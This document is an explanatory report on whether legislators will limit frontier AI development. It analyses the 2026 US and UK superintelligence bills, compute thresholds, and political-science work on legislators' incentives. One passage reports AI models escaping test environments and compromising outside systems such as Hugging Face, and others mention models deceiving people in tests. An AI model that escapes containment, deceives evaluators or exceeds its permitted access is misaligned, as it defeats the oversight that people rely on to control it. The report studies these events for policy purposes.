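# Political will to limit frontier AI development: what moves national legislators, and which countries might act first

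## What a development limit is, and what would count as political will for one

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and some legislators have called for laws that would stop companies from building artificial intelligence (AI) systems beyond a set level. An open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and other technology leaders called for a prohibition on superintelligence, broadly meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. In September 2026 members of the US Congress and of the British Parliament introduced bills to prohibit it.

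These proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. Companies that train such models are called frontier developers, and there are few of them because a single training run takes many expensive chips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. These five are most of the American frontier developers. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is Californian. Their nearest rivals are Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most other national legislatures have no frontier developer on their territory to limit.

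Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten. For a language model, a rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word-pieces in the training data, and then by six. A model with 110 billion parameters and 15 trillion word-pieces needs about 6 × (1.1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or roughly 10^25 operations. Ten thousand specialized chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish in about a month. Training compute suits legislation because a company can calculate it before training begins, and an inspector can check the figure against the chips in the building. But it tracks capability only loosely, because developers get more capable models from the same number of operations as training methods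 improve.

A development limit is a legal rule that forbids building AI models beyond a stated capability or amount of training compute, whatever they would be used for. A duty to publish or report information is not a development limit, because it doesn't forbid building anything. The limit applies to building, so it also covers models that a company trains only for its own staff. It applies regardless of the developer's intentions. For example, under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law from the British campaign group ControlAI, a developer charged with deliberately pursuing superintelligence could not argue in its defence that the work was meant to bring benefits.

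### Measures that resemble a limit

Most AI law now in force or under debate does not limit development. The most common kind requires transparency. California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, require frontier developers to disclose how they guard against catastrophic harm. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and voluntary frameworks and found the same four obligations in all of them. Developers must write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary, but they may then train a model of any size.

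A law can set a compute threshold without limiting development. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while the American bill to ban superintelligence would pause work on models above the same threshold. A developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations would have to provide documentation under the European law and would risk prison under the American bill.

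Approval before release applies only once a model exists. The Trump administration's order of June 2026 set up a voluntary version, in which companies may give the government early access to their models. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require the Secretary of Energy to establish a program for evaluating advanced AI. Even a strict approval rule that kept a dangerous model off the market would leave it on the developer's own computers, which is a large gap for anyone worried about losing control of the system.

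Rules on use, such as the AI Act's ban on social scoring, forbid a purpose but leave the model legal for everything else. Chip export controls restrict what foreigners may buy but don't limit how much companies at home can build. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill, lists export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence in other countries, alongside a prohibition at home. Governments can also apply export controls to finished models. In June 2026 the US government barred non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, but the directive did not limit what Anthropic could train next.

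### Three hard cases

A cap set above every existing model takes nothing off the market, but it is still a development limit because it forbids models that companies would otherwise try to build. The 2023 letter called for this kind of cap, which would have left GPT-4 in place and delayed its successors. A single word can change where such a cap falls. In their summary of early September, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, and some systems already on sale arguably match them. By the launch three weeks later, the definition required a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). That raises the cap, though it will stay above existing models only until developers reach it.

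A ban of this kind can also restrict work on systems well below its cap. ControlAI's draft sets the cap at systems able to neutralize or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and gives no compute figure. But the draft would also make it a crime to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. A company could commit that offense with models far less capable than superintelligence.

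A pause that lasts until a regulator exists is harder to classify. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the American bill would halt work on systems at or above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that amount, so the pause would cover the next model of every frontier developer. The pause is a development limit while it lasts. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. That is a licensing system, though the permanent ban on superintelligence would remain. The pause has no end date, so whoever controls the department's hiring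 and rule-making controls its length. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing thin rules.

A local data center moratorium is not a development limit, because it only blocks construction in one county and the developer can build in the next. A national moratorium comes closer. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on March 25 would stop construction across the country until Congress legislates on AI, and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that extends the freeze to upgrades. Its drafters had frontier AI in mind, since the U.S. Senate draft cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 call for a prohibition. But the bill sets no ceiling on capability or training compute. Companies could keep training larger models in their existing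 data centers, while a hospital group could not build a new one for modest AI work. Support for such a moratorium is evidence of a wish to slow the industry down, often because of electricity prices or land, but it is weak evidence of support for a development limit.

### Political will

*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) offers a definition meant to let observers check for political will in advance, rather than infer its absence after a government fails to act. Under this definition, political will exists when a sufficient set of decision-makers, with a common understanding of a problem on the formal agenda, is committed to supporting a commonly perceived and potentially effective solution. One decision-maker's commitment is not enough unless that person is a dictator. Political will is also specific to a solution, place and time, so on this view a country cannot have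 political will "on AI" in general.

Whose support is sufficient depends on a country's constitution. Post and colleagues use the American health-care reform of 2009–10 to show how quickly this can change. The Democrats had the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate, then lost a seat in a Massachusetts special election and had to pass the reform through an awkward combination of the Senate's own text and a budget procedure. A development limit would face the same 60-vote threshold and would also need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. In the week of the bill's launch, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call reported. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass or block most bills. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found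 ministers unwilling to support the British bill but open to narrower measures on national security.

Legislators' shared understanding of the problem is easy to overestimate. One legislator fears for jobs, another for electricity bills, and a third for human control over machines, yet they may all sound like allies at a hearing. Post and colleagues hold that intentions aimed at different problems do not amount to a common will. As a sign of shared understanding, they look for influential decision-makers starting to describe the problem in the same terms while rival descriptions fade.

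Politicians can agree on a problem but disagree about the remedy. One example is Social Security, the American pension system. Both parties accepted that a shortfall was coming, but neither would accept the other's solution, and little was done. Reactions to the superintelligence bill show a similar pattern. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. Neither was endorsing a ban, so a count of politicians who are "worried about AI" would combine those with similar views and those who want a ban.

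Commitment is the hardest part to observe. Post and colleagues suggest indirect signs, such as whether a politician would lose face by backing down, whether the politician has put staff and money into the issue, and what key constituents want. They also cite an older definition by Derick Brinkerhoff, a scholar of anticorruption policy, which includes a willingness to accept the sacrifices that action requires over time. With that addition, political will for a development limit means that enough decision-makers share a view of the problem and the remedy, and are committed to carrying a limit through at some sacrifice to themselves.

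Public support is separate from political will. Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014) argue in *Defining Public Will* that even public will differs from majority opinion, because it includes a resolve to keep acting together.

But legislators sometimes fail to act even when they have the will to. In the 1980s most members of Congress agreed that the United States had too many military bases, but each fought to save the one at home. Congress then had a commission draw up a single list of closures, which it could reject only as a whole. Post and colleagues credit this procedure with much of the success in closing bases. Legislators who would accept a limit on AI if other countries did too may face a similar problem, and a treaty might do more than persuasion to help them act.

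### A scale from statement to enforcement

Observers can't see legislators' intentions, so they have to judge political will by actions. Roughly from easiest to hardest, these are signing a statement, sponsoring a bill, securing time to debate it, winning a vote, enacting the law, and enforcing it.

Signing a statement takes a politician a few minutes and carries some risk of ridicule. How much political will the signature shows depends on the statement's wording. The Labour MP Alex Sobel, who introduced the British bill, writes that over 125 parliamentarians have joined a coalition that calls superintelligence a national security threat and supports binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Sobel wants a ban, but a licensing law would also satisfy the coalition's call for binding regulation.

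Sponsoring a bill publicly commits a legislator to particular clauses, which opponents can quote at the next election. Sponsors need not draft their own bills; ControlAI wrote Sobel's. His is a private member's bill, meaning that its sponsor is not a minister. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) observes that such bills have little chance without government backing and often serve to raise awareness. Political scientists use the term position-taking for a public stand that earns credit whether or not it changes the law. Because of that credit, sponsorship alone doesn't show whether a member expects to legislate or wants to be on record. Many sponsored bills go no further. The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025), a milder private member's measure, had its first reading in the House of Lords in March 2025, and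 Parliament lists no later stage for it. The American superintelligence bill, introduced in September 2026, remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Private members' bills rarely become law because debating time is scarce, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. A member who gets some has usually given up another cause or used up a favor for it. Time on the floor of the House of Commons, or a committee session in Congress to amend and approve a bill, is much stronger evidence of political will than a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where a minister replies but members may not call a vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety there on December 10, 2025.

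A vote extends the political risk to every member. Those who would rather have said nothing must now offend either the AI companies and their allies or the voters who want a limit, and party leaders lose some goodwill by scheduling the vote. A vote is also the first step at which an outsider can count the legislators who support a limit and compare that number with the one the constitution requires.

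Enactment also requires the consent of the executive, which will take the blame if investment leaves. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed S.B. 53, a bill from the same senator without that requirement. CSIS finds that this is the general pattern in the American states, where the strictest proposals failed and the moderate ones became law. A bill that starts as a development limit can therefore become law as a transparency requirement, and it should then no longer count as a limit.

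Enforcement requires money every year and court fights with very rich companies. Post and colleagues describe passing a law and then withholding its funding as a popular way to undermine it; many governments have done this to their own anticorruption agencies. A development limit would be easy to undermine in the same way, because the public can't see training runs. Under ControlAI's draft, designated suppliers of computing power would record who uses how much of it and, as far as they know, for what purpose, and would show the government these records on request. Officials would still have to read the records and act on them. Employing inspectors is a better sign of commitment than proposing long prison terms, which requires nothing of a bill's sponsors until it passes.

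The steps are not evenly spaced, and the same step is harder to take in some countries than in others. A parliament in a country with no frontier developer could enact a limit without closing any laboratories, while an American senator who votes for one opposes some of the richest companies in the country. The senator may well have shown more political will, even though voting for a limit is a lower step than enacting one.

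## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version a day later. The British and American bills define superintelligence differently, and both also restrict systems that fall short of it. The restrictions on those systems would affect companies first, since no system now on sale clearly meets either definition of superintelligence.

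*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills to fears that powerful systems are escaping human control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of a closed test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) lists these incidents, and one at Meta, as AI escaping human control. That description fits the OpenAI case better than the others. Anthropic's models got online because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, according to *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (Mondaq, 2026), and a badly configured test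 gave Meta's model internet access.

Sanders's office also presented the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each committed to pausing or stopping development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards.

### The American bill

The American bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines by two alternative tests. A system counts if its mental abilities surpass those of humans in "most domains", or if it is powerful enough to wipe out humanity or take away its control, for example by bringing down the federal government. This definition is from the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release. A system that could design and release a deadly virus might count even if it was useless at law and accounting,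 and a harmless system would count if it outperformed people at most mental work.

The sponsors had narrowed the first test since early September. Besides dropping the word "match", they replaced "a broad range of domains or tasks" with "most domains". The earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level, but the later press release doesn't mention them. If the bill itself leaves them out, a company could lawfully hold a model just below that level, even knowing that a little more training would push the model past it.

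The bill also bans systems below the ceiling if they have "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call gives as examples the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The ban could cover ordinary commercial models, since researchers have already caught some of them deceiving people in tests. Whether it does depends largely on how capable of deception a model must be to count under the law.

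The pause on advanced AI instead uses a numerical threshold of 10^25 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that under the House bill, the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose or corrects its behavior. Read literally, the rule would stop a company from fixing a dangerous fault in a model already on sale by retraining it.

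The threshold is low compared with earlier American proposals. The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill of 2025 set one ten times as high, at 10^26 operations of training compute, according to Congress Docket. That bill also defines superintelligence but does not specify a response to it. Under the text on Congress.wiki, officials would develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalization, and send Congress a recommendation within 360 days. Sanders and Casar would impose the ban first and have a department work out the details.

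That department would be part of the cabinet and take advice from a board of AI experts. According to Tom's Guide, it would monitor frontier models from development onward and could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. If a company built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. The Trump administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models, so the bill would reverse federal policy. It would also put a presidential appointee in charge of the department.

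Certain company decision-makers, and individuals working outside any company, could face up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly broke the law, which roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The sponsors compare this maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could forfeit its assets and intellectual property and also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that dissolves the company and cancels its charter. Dissolution would deter a developer valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars far more than any fine.

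### The British bill

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI draft the British bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Under the draft's definition, a superintelligence must be a system that can neutralize or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police, and that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" by doing so. The definition doesn't compare the system with human intelligence. The wording of the bill as introduced, which Mondaq quotes, is almost identical to the draft's.

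A chatbot that helped a burglar avoid a patrol would not meet the definition, because it would circumvent the police without damaging national security. A trading system that crashed the banks by mistake would not meet it either, because it might do serious damage but not by defeating any of the listed authorities.

Before the bill, Sobel championed an amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), that defined superintelligence differently and would have created emergency powers to shut AI systems down. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition of superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The September bill doesn't require the system to act autonomously, so it would also cover a system directed by a hostile government or a criminal gang. ControlAI hoped NC12 would put the first definition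 of superintelligence into law. It is unclear whether MPs ever voted on the amendment.

Most of the draft deals with what it calls precursors to superintelligence. The first group is resources. Compute is the only resource the Home Secretary would have to list, and the draft does not cap it. Suppliers would have to keep the customer records described earlier and report any suspicion that a customer was using their chips to commit an offense under the act.

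The second group in the draft consists of four skills: hacking, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it independently, with human involvement that is nominal or limited to supplying resources and carrying out the system's directions. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions for developers to take against material improvements in these skills, such as filtering training data and avoiding training methods that reward hacking. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a written explanation of the threats they address and why each precaution should help, then review that explanation at least every six months.

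The draft calls the third group accelerants and names only one, automated AI research. Intentionally pursuing it would carry the same penalties as pursuing superintelligence. But research counts as automated only if AI systems determine or materially influence its aims or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. A laboratory could therefore keep using AI to write its code, but could not set out to build agents that choose their own experiments and run them unsupervised. The approval requirement is the weak point, because a company might try to comply by having an employee click through each stage. The draft's rules on skills disregard human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its rules on research have no such wording.

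For the main offenses, an individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily amount if the offense continues. After a conviction, the court would also order the forfeiture and destruction of the model, its training data and the specialized hardware, except for anything needed as evidence.

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction halting a developer's work for up to six months, with renewals, even if the developer had broken no law. The Home Secretary would need to reasonably believe that one of the listed skills was approaching a level that threatened national security. Inspectors could test a model without letting its developer watch, which would make it harder for a company to train a model to pass the government's tests.

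An offense under the British bill requires that a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organizational steps take place in Britain. OpenAI could therefore train a model entirely in Texas without committing one. Google DeepMind might commit one even if it used American data centers, because a London team that designed and directed the training would be doing much of the technical work in Britain.

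Because so much of the industry is abroad, the draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty establishing a worldwide prohibition, with inspection, enforcement and measures to induce other countries to join. Britain would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year, and the government would report to Parliament annually on its progress. Sobel wants AI safety to be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The American bill would also make it national policy to pursue international agreements, and the new department and the State Department would work on them together. Neither ban would wait for a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without one.

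### One model under both definitions

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The model beats most professionals at programming, mathematics and legal drafting, and it can break into a poorly defended company network without human help. It is bad at managing long projects, and nobody has seen it resist control.

The American pause would apply to this model based solely on the amount of computing used to train it. The developer would know before training began that the run was illegal, and prosecutors could prove the case from computing records. It is much less clear whether the model is also a superintelligence. That depends on how many domains officials count besides programming, mathematics and law, and how finely they divide them. The new department would presumably decide first, and the courts would have the final say in a prosecution. The second test is easier to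 apply here, since breaking into a company's network falls far short of overthrowing the government.

Under the British definition the model is almost certainly not a superintelligence, but its developer could still be prosecuted over its hacking ability. If an expert in evaluating AI would consider the improvement in this skill a meaningful increase, the draft presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Prosecutors would also have to show that the company failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have. Breaching the Home Secretary's precautions would normally prove this, if the breach was connected with the risk. A company that deliberately trained the model to hack independently would be in a worse position, because the draft treats that as an activity designed to facilitate superintelligence.

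If better training methods produced the same model with 5 × 10^24 operations, the American pause would no longer apply unless the department lowered the threshold, though the ban on precursor characteristics might. The result under the British bill would not change. A very large model that only predicts the shapes of proteins, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, would exceed the reported American threshold and be subject to the pause, despite Casar's hope that AI will bring medical breakthroughs. The British bill would have little bearing on it unless the model gave the system some independent ability to develop weapons.

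The American threshold is more predictable for companies, while the British skills test tracks the danger more closely. But the British approach depends heavily on the Home Secretary, who would write the precautions and decide when to intervene. A Home Secretary who thought the law was a mistake could write weak rules that still met its wording, much as an unwilling American president could end the pause early.

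### The dispute over defining the ban

Some supporters of a ban think definitions of this kind are a mistake. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, an essay that predates both bills, discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that equals human ability across most tasks. Some of those proposals define the forbidden system as whatever could lead to human extinction. The essay objects that the law has to prevent this harm, but a definition based on it gives a court nothing to apply until the harm has happened. Courts can tolerate some vagueness in the definitions of ordinary crimes because a wrong verdict doesn't endanger civilization.

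As a remedy, the essay proposes banning concrete precursors with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties did, and applying strict liability, under which prosecutors need not prove intent or carelessness. It argues that export controls and product liability already work this way, and that without clear lines, companies would meet the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose.

Both bills define superintelligence by what a system is able to do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a disaster. But that ability would be hard to prove. No one can safely test whether a model could defeat the British army, and an expert witness for the developer would no doubt say that it couldn't. The American test of whether a system could disempower humanity has the same problem. The "most domains" criterion is at least measurable, but people can argue about it indefinitely.

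Both bills restrict precursors to superintelligence, as the essay recommends, and the American one adds a compute threshold that leaves little room for dispute. But they depart from the essay's advice on strict liability. The American prison terms require recklessness, and the main British offenses require either intent or reckless disregard. The British offense of failing to take the prescribed precautions comes closest to strict liability because it needs no proof of intent, though a developer could plead a reasonable excuse and the penalty is only a fine. The drafters have good reason to be cautious, since few legislatures would send a researcher to prison for life over an honest mistake. The British draft also promises reduced liability to people who report accidents.

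Precise thresholds, however, go out of date. The American bill adjusts its compute figure every year, and the British draft lets the Home Secretary add new skills to the list with Parliament's approval. Both approaches require giving someone discretion to move the line, which brings back some of the uncertainty the threshold was meant to remove. Even so, the essay argues persuasively that if either bill were to stop a dangerous system in time, it would most likely be through the compute threshold or the precursor rules, and that the headline definition would serve mainly to explain to the public what those provisions are for.

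The word "superintelligence" is also causing confusion. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the American government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he added. Common Dreams concluded that Trump did not know the term's specific meaning. A statutory definition would prevail over this usage in court, but an opponent could still describe a ban on superintelligence as a ban on AI during a campaign.

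### Progress by December 2026

The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Referral is routine and doesn't show that anyone on a committee wants to take a bill up. Both bills were still in committee in the autumn, with no reported vote. The American proposal has reached sponsorship, the second step on the scale from statement to enforcement.

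The American bill's known sponsors come from the left of the Democratic caucus. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, has since called for a pause and a ban to be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". Several employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong". Such endorsements don't add votes in Congress, but they make it harder to dismiss the sponsors as ignorant of the technology.

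Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) judged that even if the effort goes nowhere, it shows that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. That description closely fits position-taking, but the sponsors also wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, but the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The number of colleagues who sign the new version will be better evidence of support than anything available now.

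In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham asking the government to back Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their letter is stronger evidence of support than membership of the coalition of over 125 parliamentarians, because the signatories endorsed this particular bill. But they have only signed a statement, and they make up about one in twenty members of the two houses combined.

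The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers had previously been noncommittal. In a written answer in November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said there was considerable debate and uncertainty about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She pointed out that existing rules already applied to AI.

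The second reading, when the Commons debates a bill's general principles, was due on Friday, November 13, 2026. On Fridays set aside for private members' bills, MPs take the bills in order, and once debating time runs out, a single objection can stop a bill from progressing that day. It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's bill or what happened to it. A scheduled date does not guarantee a debate, so the British bill also belongs at the sponsorship stage unless a record shows that MPs debated it.

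The emergency power to halt dangerous work for six months at a time may be the part of the bill with the best chance of becoming law. Ministers could adopt it without banning superintelligence, and it could be included in the narrower national security measures that Figueiredo described.

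## What a legislator gains and risks by backing a limit

By December 2026 both superintelligence bills had sponsors, but neither had a reported vote. Political scientists could have expected this from general work on legislators' motives, much of which starts from David Mayhew's *Congress* (1974, reissued 2004). Mayhew assumed that members of the US Congress want only re-election and worked out how they would then behave. Wikisum's *Mayhew*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists three activities. Members advertise, making their names known with little mention of issues; claim credit for benefits they say they delivered, such as a grant or a new bridge; and take positions.

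Legislators can't easily claim credit for a limit on AI development. Voters have to find the claim credible, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare points out. Claims about local projects are easy to believe because people can drive over a new bridge. They can't see a model that nobody built, and each member of the House casts only one of 435 votes on the law that prevented it. Even ordinary legislative success brings little reward. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) reports that constituents know little about how effective their representatives are, and that more effective lawmakers do no better in general elections.

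Legislators benefit from taking a position as soon as they take it. On Mayhew's account, unless a law brings local benefits, members gain nothing more by passing it or making it work, so they have little reason to care about the drafting. A sponsor can tell voters that she wants to ban superintelligence, and few of them will ask whether the clause on fine-tuning would also stop a company from repairing a faulty model.

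Vague positions are safer for a legislator than precise ones because fewer people disagree with them. For example, more parliamentarians joined the British coalition for binding regulation than signed the letter supporting Sobel's bill.

### What voters can trace to a vote

Mayhew's reasoning doesn't explain why Congress sometimes passes laws that help everyone a little at the expense of a few powerful groups. R. Douglas Arnold tried to explain this in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, from the same collection of student notes, legislators consider not only attentive voters but also what inattentive voters might come to want and how likely they are to take notice. Inattentive voters are more likely to take notice when a policy's effects are large, come early and fall close to home, and when an instigator is available to complain about them.

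The harm that a development limit aims to prevent could be enormous, but it lies in the future and isn't tied to any particular district. Some of the losses caused by the limit would be easier to trace. If a developer canceled a data center because of it, people in the town that expected the jobs would know which law to blame and could look up how their representative had voted. But after an AI disaster, voters could also look up who had opposed the limit, so a cautious legislator may prefer not to vote on it at all.

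The best-known instigator in this literature is Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998) quotes Arnold's explanation that Nader succeeded by labeling votes in Congress as pro- or anticonsumer, not by organizing consumers, which was nearly impossible. Journalists spread the labels and election challengers used them. After Nader had roused the public several times, the threat of a label was enough to worry some legislators. Environmental groups copied the method with the "Dirty Dozen", a list of the members with the worst records.

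Campaigners for a limit on AI could do the same, but they need votes to score. As long as party leaders keep a bill off the floor, a scorecard can only list sponsors and signatories, so members who have stayed silent don't have to defend a position.

Supporters of a measure can also make it harder to trace to individual legislators, often by putting a risky provision into a large bill that members can support for other reasons. A compute threshold inside an annual defense bill, or a law that let a department choose the threshold later, would expose members to less blame than a stand-alone ban but also earn them less credit.

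*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments on Arnold's theory. Political elites responded to whether voters could connect a policy, or the problem behind it, to the elites' own actions, but prospective voters were indifferent to both connections. Legislators may therefore be guarding against a reaction most voters would not have, although a survey can't reproduce the anger that follows a real disaster.

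### Organized opponents and unorganized beneficiaries

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays for them and who benefits. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, sets out the four combinations:

| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread out |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics | Entrepreneurial politics |
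| **Costs spread out** | Client politics | Majoritarian politics |

A development limit looks like what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. A handful of companies would bear most of the immediate cost, while a lower risk of catastrophe would benefit everyone, including people not yet born. The term refers to the political entrepreneur, who takes up the cause of people who have not organized to press it themselves. American sugar subsidies, by contrast, are a case of client politics. They bring a few growers a lot of money and cost each shopper very little, so the growers lobby hard and the shoppers don't notice.

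*Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching text that adapts Wilson's scheme, says that a proposal usually fails when only its opponents have organized. It gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who are badly organized because they don't yet know who they are. Future victims of an AI disaster don't know either. Such proposals occasionally succeed after a shock gets the public's attention, or after an entrepreneur builds an organization to support them, as ControlAI is trying to do. According to the text, opponents can be expected to respond to a shock by asking for more study, because delay gives the public time to lose interest.

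DeLong reports a serious objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will gain and who will lose from a policy. Nobody knows this about a limit on AI. If more capable models would cure diseases, a limit would harm future patients everywhere, and that harm would be as widely spread as the limit's benefits.

A limit might even help some companies, such as a developer that was ahead when a cap froze the market. Melnick describes a similar business interest behind the 1977 Clean Air Act, when environmentalists joined producers of high-sulfur coal to secure a rule requiring scrubbers, devices that clean the smoke from power plants. But Melnick also finds that business is usually the junior partner in such coalitions and can't sustain a policy for long after the campaigners lose influence.

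### Whether voters reward prevention

A development limit is a preventive measure, and voters have a poor record of rewarding prevention. The best evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), in which Healy and Malhotra combined federal spending, disaster damage and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for nearly all of the 3,141 American counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the result, and they also removed national swings.

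Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county added about 0.77 percentage points to the vote for the president's party, and nationally it took about $27,000 of relief to gain one vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on voting, yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented over $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the U.S. federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

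Voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within one presidential term, which counts against the explanation that the benefits arrive after the president who paid for them has left. They also did not respond more to the largest projects. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which is hard to explain by short memories. The clearest difference was that relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, did not. This is discouraging for supporters of a limit, which would not pay anyone. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether individual payments would make preparedness popular too, because only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending took that form.

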